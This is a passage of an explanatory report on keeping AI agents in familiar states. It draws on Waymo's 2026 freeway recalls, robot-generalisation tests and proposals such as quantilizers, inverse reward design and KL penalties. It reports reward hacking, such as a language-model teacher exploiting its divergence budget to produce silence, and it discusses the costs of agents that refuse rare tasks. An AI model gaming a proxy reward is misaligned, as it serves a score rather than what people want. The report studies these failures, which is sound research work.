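It wasn't enough to prevent further closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on another freeway. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's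 driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers and equipment in the closed lanes.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over the closed lanes and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

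A ban on freeways is much less selective than a density constraint, since it also forbids keeping to a lane on an empty, ordinary freeway. But a car can obey the ban without recognising construction zones, which some of these cars had failed to do.

An agent can notice that a situation is dangerous and still respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate while it worked on a permanent fix.

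### What a density constraint would have done

Neither Waymo nor the regulators blame any of these failures on a density constraint or the lack of one. Waymo attributes the delays during the power cut to the confirmation step, and the freeway incidents to recognition and priorities. It doesn't say how common dark signals or lane closures were in its training data, or whether its software restricts the cars to familiar states. The cases show that hesitation and misplaced confidence both cause problems on real roads, but not how much of either problem came from how the software handles rare situations.

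A rough comparison suggests that a density constraint could have made things worse at the dark signals. Under their actual rule, the cars could cross and requested confirmation only some of the time, whereas a constraint strict enough to reject dark signals would have delayed them at every one.

In the freeway case, the effect of a constraint depends on what it measures. If the software mistook the closed lane for an open one, the state it passed to the constraint would have looked like ordinary freeway driving, and the constraint would have allowed the car to enter. A constraint on the raw camera images might have detected the cones. If the software recognised the closure but was avoiding something else, a constraint could have ruled out driving between cones at speed, which must be rare in any record of good driving. The car would then have needed another option, but staying in its lane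 might have meant hitting the other hazard, and stopping on a freeway is dangerous and probably also rare in the data. This is the same kind of dead end as in Kang and colleagues' number-line example.

A density constraint therefore needs a fallback, and the obvious one is stopping. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. This is usually safe for a single car on a quiet street. During the power cut, however, stopped cars were part of the problem, and Waymo eventually took its fleet off the streets to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles.

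The cars' general safety record is good, but it is weak evidence about either failure. In Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study found a smaller difference over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

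Crash rates omit incidents without a collision, such as when a car blocks an intersection for half an hour or drives through a construction zone and, by chance, hits no one. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the closure incidents took place. Even a perfect crash comparison would be a poor measure of behavior in rare situations, because common ones make up nearly all the miles. The number of cars involved also matters. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, as one would expect of cars running the same program, while human drivers would have decided separately.

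### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

Robot laboratories can choose the combinations they test, so their results are easier to relate to premise 3. Most recent tests use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes unseen combinations of scenes, objects and actions as the hardest task for these models.

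In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report some of the most extensive tests. Their company, Physical Intelligence, trained a model with about five billion parameters on recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people, and images and text from the web. The model is a policy and does not plan with a world model, but in some tests it also received images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate image generator produced these images from the current view and the instruction. Ai and colleagues call the generator a world model, although it predicts the result of an instruction rather than of a particular movement.

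One test was run in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It had 14 scenarios, each with a series of three to six instructions, such as to tidy objects or clean up a spill. The new model followed far more of the instructions correctly than the company's two earlier models did.

In another test, the model folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. The company had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light two-armed robots and never on UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten human operators, who averaged 375 hours of controlling robots remotely but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6%. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished folds, the humans scored 90.9% and the model 85.6%. The similar success rates are only limited evidence that the model matched the humans, because an 80% success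 rate over even 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 66% to 90%.

In the recorded movements, human operators on the small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the model instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the longer arms better. Restricting the robot to the movements recorded for this task would have prevented the better grip.

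Ai and colleagues also tested whether the model had only learned its teachers' habits, the problem that appeared in AnyGoal's simulated tasks. Their recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the reverse. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the generated pictures were critical to success. The picture generator had learned from web images and videos as well as robot recordings, so it could depict a result that the robot data lacked. Whether a situation is rare therefore depends on which data the developer includes, and a density constraint based only on robot recordings would not account for what the system had learned from the web.

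In the best-known example, Ai and colleagues asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no robot data. The Decoder reports that the team found only two related episodes in the training data. According to BusinessGhana, one showed a different robot pushing an air fryer shut and the other a robot putting a plastic bottle inside one. This is close to a combinatorial gap. A threshold based on the number of examples would have opened the bridge in the delivery example, but it wouldn't help much here because there are only two.

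The robot failed when the researchers told it only to do the whole task, but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato. The model could perform the separate steps in a new setting, but needed a human to put them in order. The researchers then used the spoken instructions, without recording any new movements, to train a second policy that gave the steps automatically. The robot did about as well with this policy as it had with the person.

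Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks seen in training and lie between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. At these rates, the robot fails at least twice as often on the unseen tasks and pairings, and sometimes more than four times as often. That may be acceptable when the worst result is a dropped potato. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), which also tests new combinations on a real robot, states that its laboratory experiments measure generalisation, not safety in open deployment.

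Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large that skills related to an "unseen" task may appear in it under another label or as part of another task. They argue that remixing such pieces is what compositional generalisation means. But if the robot succeeded because the data contained hidden examples of the task, its success is poor evidence about combinations that really are missing, which matters to a developer deciding whether to relax a density constraint.

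One of their experiments avoids part of this problem by changing the training data. They trained one model without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The model without the varied data did much worse on short new tasks than the other, which still did well. For a robot that has to handle new combinations, the variety of its recordings evidently matters more than their number.

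## What familiarity protects, and what it costs in competitiveness

So far, this report has discussed keeping an agent in well-sampled states because its world model may be wrong elsewhere. Several safety proposals instead rely on familiarity because the agent's goal may be wrong. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the agent a proxy, a simpler reward that usually correlates with what they want. An agent that maximises the proxy may find an action that scores well but that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

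### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an answer to reward hacking. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes an agent that starts from a base distribution D, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random. "Familiar" here means likely under D.

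The agent only discards some actions and scales up the rest, so its probability Q(a) of taking any action a has a limit:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the human whose actions it samples. If the human would cause a disaster in one of every million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause it in at most one of every 100,000. The bound holds even if the utility function omits the disaster or the world model fails to predict it, because both affect only how the quantilizer ranks actions.

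The protection weakens over many decisions. If the agent quantilizes six decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as under the base distribution D. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The method also needs a trustworthy base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where it would come from.

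Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the true score. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopper for leaning forward, while the true score counted staying up and moving ahead. An agent that maximised the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the maximiser on the true score in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two.

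### Rewards that the designer never tested

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target over dirt and grass. She writes a reward that favours dirt over grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never thought of. Its world model can predict where every move leads, but it has no information about how much Alice would mind the lava. "Familiar" here means the environment Alice had in mind when she wrote the reward.

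Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. The value of a route is w · φ, where φ lists its features, such as the number of grass squares, and w lists their weights. The robot estimates how probable each set of weights is:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the reward that Alice wrote, and φ̃ lists the average features of the routes it produces in her training environment. β is how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that make every route look good. No training route crosses lava, so the evidence leaves the weight on lava uncertain. The robot then draws many possible weights from this distribution and plans as if the worst of them applied at each step.

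This method has been tested in experiments but has no safety theorem. On test maps with about 5% lava, robots that took the reward literally drove into the lava far more often than robots using the method. The method worked reliably when the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, and less well when a classifier first had to label terrain it had never seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold", because nobody had specified that gold was good.

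The test maps also arranged dirt and grass in new ways, and the robot could cross these arrangements because it already knew the weights of both. Inverse reward design therefore measures familiarity part by part, but it measures how well the robot knows what the designer wants rather than how well it can predict what happens next.

### Events without a precedent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) call an event unprecedented if it has never happened in the agent's history. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many world models. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human, when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every option looks worthless.

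To see why this agent avoids a new event E, take the true model and change one thing: if E ever happens, all later rewards are zero. Nothing in the agent's history contradicts this altered model. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set and gives E a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The resulting guarantee is:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(E)

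where w(E) is the probability that the agent gave the altered model at the start. If w(E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999999.

Designers don't have to describe E in advance, which is a great advantage when they can't list every disaster. But the theorem applies equally to harmless events. In the grid of winds and roads, the first trip on road 6 in wind 7 is as unprecedented as a first crash. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to act on any regularity in which it has more than 99% confidence, so a lower β allows some of these trips but protects against fewer disasters.

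The agent provably does at least as well as its mentor eventually, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. The proof that it can do better than its mentor covers only a toy example with coin flips, and the argument that it would outperform humans elsewhere is informal. The agent requires far too much computation to build except with very simple sets of models.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

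Developers of language models often penalise a model for its KL divergence from a base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what this penalty protects. Here, "familiar" means likely under a trusted policy. If the base policy gives an outcome probability p, making that outcome certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows an agent to make a one-in-22,000 outcome certain. Any finite limit rules out what the base policy never does, so if the base policy is the trusted policy itself, the agent inherits its absolute refusals.

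In practice, the base policy is learned by imitating a trusted human. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions that the human would never take. The agent can then take one of these actions without exceeding its limit on divergence from the base policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, a nearly reward-maximising policy falls within this limit once something simple and unprecedented happens. Collecting more data barely helps, because such events keep occurring.

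They found a mild version of this in a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied cheerfully. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent had a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation and used much of it early on to establish silence on both sides. Continuing the silence then used almost none. A separate model judged the original teacher better than this agent in 89% of comparisons.

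A limit on actions is weakest in rare states, which is a reason to limit states too, as a density constraint does. Cohen and colleagues instead propose comparing several plausible imitators and giving each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one imitator matches the trusted policy, the agent never does anything that policy would never do. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. There is no practical algorithm for this yet, and the researchers concede that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance".

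### The competitiveness argument

All these proposals give up some performance. If a restricted agent refuses valuable work that a rival's agent completes, customers may switch to the rival. The developer may then loosen the rule until it protects very little, or drop it. The performance lost to a safety rule therefore affects how much protection the rule provides in practice.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind discusses a related measure, limiting how strongly an agent optimises. It expects "a significant performance cost" because the limit would hold back planning everywhere, and it doesn't expect the benefit to justify the loss. A density constraint is more selective, since it leaves the agent free in common states. Its effect on performance depends on how often rare situations arise and how much the agent loses by refusing to act in them.

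### A break-even calculation

Let f be the share of tasks that involve a rare situation, and p the share of those situations in which the agent would act well. Compared with acting well, refusing loses R and acting wrongly loses W. The average loss per task is then:

Always refuse: f R

Always act: f (1 − p) W

Acting is better when p is above the break-even accuracy:

p* = 1 − R / W

The frequency f cancels out. It determines how much is at stake, but not which policy is better.

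In an invented example, a delivery robot meets a rare situation on 2% of its trips. Refusing to act costs $20, because staff have to fetch the parcel, and a wrong action costs $2,000 on average, so acting is cheaper only if the robot would act well more than 99% of the time. Averaged over all trips, refusing costs 40 cents per trip. Acting costs $2 per trip if the robot acts well 95% of the time, and 20 cents if it acts well 99.5% of the time.

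The next table keeps the cost of refusing at $20. Its last column lists how many rare situations in a row the robot must handle correctly to show, with 95% confidence, that it is above break-even.

| Loss from a wrong action | Break-even accuracy | Successes needed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% | 5 |
| $2,000 | 99% | about 300 |
| $2,000,000 | 99.999% | about 300,000 |

Physical Intelligence's robot, which succeeded on 60% to 80% of unseen tasks, would pass only the first of these thresholds. To meet the last threshold, a developer would need so much data on rare situations that many of them would no longer be rare in the dataset.

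A developer also has to measure p on the actions the planner chooses, because an ordinary accuracy test doesn't capture model exploitation and can make the robot look safer than it is. R is not always small either, as when Waymo cars stopped during San Francisco's power cut.

The robot doesn't have to choose between always acting and always refusing. Suppose that it acts well 95% of the time and has a warning signal that stops 90% of its wrong actions and 10% of its good ones. The average loss per trip is

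0.02 × [0.95 × 0.1 × $20 + 0.05 × (0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $2,000)] ≈ $0.26

This is less than the 40 cents for always refusing, although 95% is far below break-even. A fairly good warning signal can therefore help more than a better world model.

Competition can push a developer to let an agent act even when acting isn't worthwhile overall. Suppose the delivery firm pays only $200 of the $2,000 and injured pedestrians bear the rest. The firm's break-even accuracy then falls to 90%. At 95% accuracy, removing the restriction saves the firm 20 cents per trip but raises the total loss from 40 cents to $2. The competitiveness argument may therefore be correct as a prediction that the firm will remove the restriction, but it doesn't justify removing it.

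### A correct prediction can serve the wrong goal

The best reply to the overconservatism argument is that in familiar states, people have checked the world model and also seen what the reward leads to, approved or corrected it, and found many of the hazards. In a new combination, the agent may predict every event correctly and still choose a result that nobody wants.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that this can happen without any prediction error, using agents trained directly in the environment rather than in a learned model of it. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the states and actions that a base policy visits. For example, a traffic planner who wants short commutes might reward high average speed, because the two go together when people drive normally. In traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and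 language-model training, agents that maximised the proxy earned less true reward than the base policy. Agents that were also penalised for visiting different states and actions from the base policy earned more.

A short calculation shows why rare states matter here. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an unrelated part. An agent can gain at most √((1 − r²) χ²) from the unrelated part, so

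true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

Here χ² measures how far the agent's visits depart from those of the base policy:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ is the share of time that the agent spends in each state and action, and μ₀ is the base policy's share. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the formula guarantees an improvement only if χ² is below 6.25. An agent that spends 10% of its time where the base policy spends 0.1% has a χ² of about 10, however well it predicts what happens there.

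Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that staying near familiar states can protect an agent even when its reward is completely wrong. They trained offline agents on standard datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On the hopper task, many of these agents did better than the behaviour policy, and some beat agents trained on the true reward. The algorithms penalise leaving the data, so the agents learned to stay within it for as long as possible. If the data mostly show robots staying upright, the agents learn to stay upright too. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that data with the opposite bias could produce bad behaviour even when the reward is right.

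In the break-even calculation, p therefore has to be the probability that the prediction and the goal are both right. If the delivery robot's predictions are right in 99.5% of rare situations and its goal is right in 97%, and the two are independent, it acts well in only 96.5%. That is below the 99% break-even accuracy, even though the predictions alone are above it.

### When approval carries over to new combinations

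A defender of the overconservatism argument can answer that people's wishes have parts too, so an agent could work out what they want in a new combination. This is true if, as in the additive grid, the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its parts and the training situations let the agent separate those values. A new route over dirt and grass meets both conditions.

Another of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests broke the second condition. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The training results would have been the same whichever sensor Alice's reward relied on, so they didn't show which one to trust. The robot with inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

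The American driver has the same problem. In America, "keep right" and "keep to the legal side" always require the same thing, so a planner whose goal was "keep right" would drive on the correct side of every American road. In Britain, it would drive on the wrong side even with a perfect model of British roads. It would do so even on the empty road, which seemed the easiest case for the overconservatism argument.

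The first condition fails when people's approval depends on the combination. Suppose a householder watched a cleaning robot use bleach one day and ammonia the next, and was happy with both. The robot's model correctly predicts that mixing them gives off toxic gas, but if its reward counts only clean tiles, the robot has no reason to avoid the mixture. The combination matters here as the w₁₂ term did in the coasting-car sum, but through the householder's wishes instead of the physics.

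Good prediction can help here, though. A robot that predicts the gas can notice that no outcome the householder approved of contained any, and ask before mixing, whereas one with a poor model wouldn't know to ask. The robot checks for unfamiliar features in the predicted outcome, so a rare present state alone doesn't stop it. This works only if the robot's description of outcomes includes the things people care about.

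In many rare situations, people want the same things they usually do. At a dead traffic light, for example, they still want the car to cross without hitting anyone. Familiar behaviour also isn't always approved behaviour, since a record full of speeding drivers makes speeding familiar. Carey's post *when to use quantilization* says demonstrations are useful on the assumption that teachers rarely commit the failures they forget to mention in the reward. Density is therefore a rough guide to what people want, as it is to what a model can predict.

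### Ways to reduce the cost

| Remedy | What the agent regains | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a human | rare tasks that a human can do or judge | speed and independence |
| Testing familiarity part by part | new combinations of familiar parts | protection against interactions missing from the list |
| Collecting data in the gap | situations that the developer can stage safely | money, and some protection against a wrong reward |
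| Allowing reversible trials | tasks in which the agent can undo its mistakes | protection if the agent misjudges what it can undo |

Asking a human is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses both wrong predictions and wrong goals. In the delivery example, if a remote worker costs $2 per request and makes a $2,000 mistake once in 1,000 requests, asking costs $4 on average, compared with $20 for refusing. This lower cost strengthens the case for caution by raising the accuracy that the robot needs to act alone from 99% to 99.8%.

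Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that if you cube the probability that their imitator asks for help at each step, the total over all steps is finite. The agent could still ask many questions. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, it would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Requests can also arrive all at once, as Waymo's did. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous plan that they would never have carried out themselves. Letting the mentor act may therefore be safer than asking them to approve the agent's plan.

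The part-by-part test described in the theory section adds no delay and needs no staff, but it has to cover the reward as well as the dynamics. A developer who checks only that steering and braking are familiar will miss the difference between "keep right" and "keep to the legal side". The test also misses interactions that nobody listed, such as the one between bleach and ammonia.

Collecting data in the gap lets the developer keep the density constraint, and small amounts of well-chosen data helped Hansen and Wang's model considerably. However, Li, Misra and colleagues found that broader data raise the best performance an agent can reach with the right reward but can also make it more sensitive to a wrong one. If the new recordings include crashes, crashes also become familiar states. The developer has to check the reward on the new data, or collect them only from drivers whose behaviour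 is acceptable.

Trials work well where mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator or with a robot that can put a cup back. They give the agent evidence that no offline record contains. But the agent has to predict whether it can undo an action in an unfamiliar state, and it may get that prediction wrong. Cohen and Hutter note that traps, meaning irreversible mistakes, make it impossible to guarantee a limit on an agent's total losses in general environments. A trial also shows only what happened, so a person still has to judge whether the result was welcome.

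A developer can combine these remedies. The delivery robot could act alone when both the dynamics and the predicted outcome pass a part-by-part test, try a reversible action when only the dynamics are in doubt, and ask a human about anything else.

### How much of the cost researchers have measured

The measurements so far come mostly from simulations. In Kang and colleagues' threshold sweep, performance fell at the strictest setting, while NEUBAY scored lower on average than the best conservative methods. The survival instinct complicates such comparisons, because a conservative agent may score well thanks to the behaviour in its data. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend also training agents on wrong rewards, to show how much of the score comes from the data.

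When the reward was only a proxy, restricting the agent often improved its performance on the true goal. Carey found that quantilizers did better on that goal than a maximiser, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that restriction helped in all four of their realistic environments. Restricted agents look worse when measured by the proxy, so a company that judges its agents by clicks or completed tasks may conclude that restriction makes them less competitive, even though its users would benefit.

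The claim that restricted agents will lose to unrestricted ones in the market is based on argument rather than market data. Google DeepMind's statement about limited optimisation is a forecast, and Cohen and colleagues' concession about top performance is a theoretical judgement. None of these works includes data on which agents customers chose or why developers loosened a rule. Waymo cited the size of its fleet, not pressure from a rival, as its reason for revising its confirmation step.
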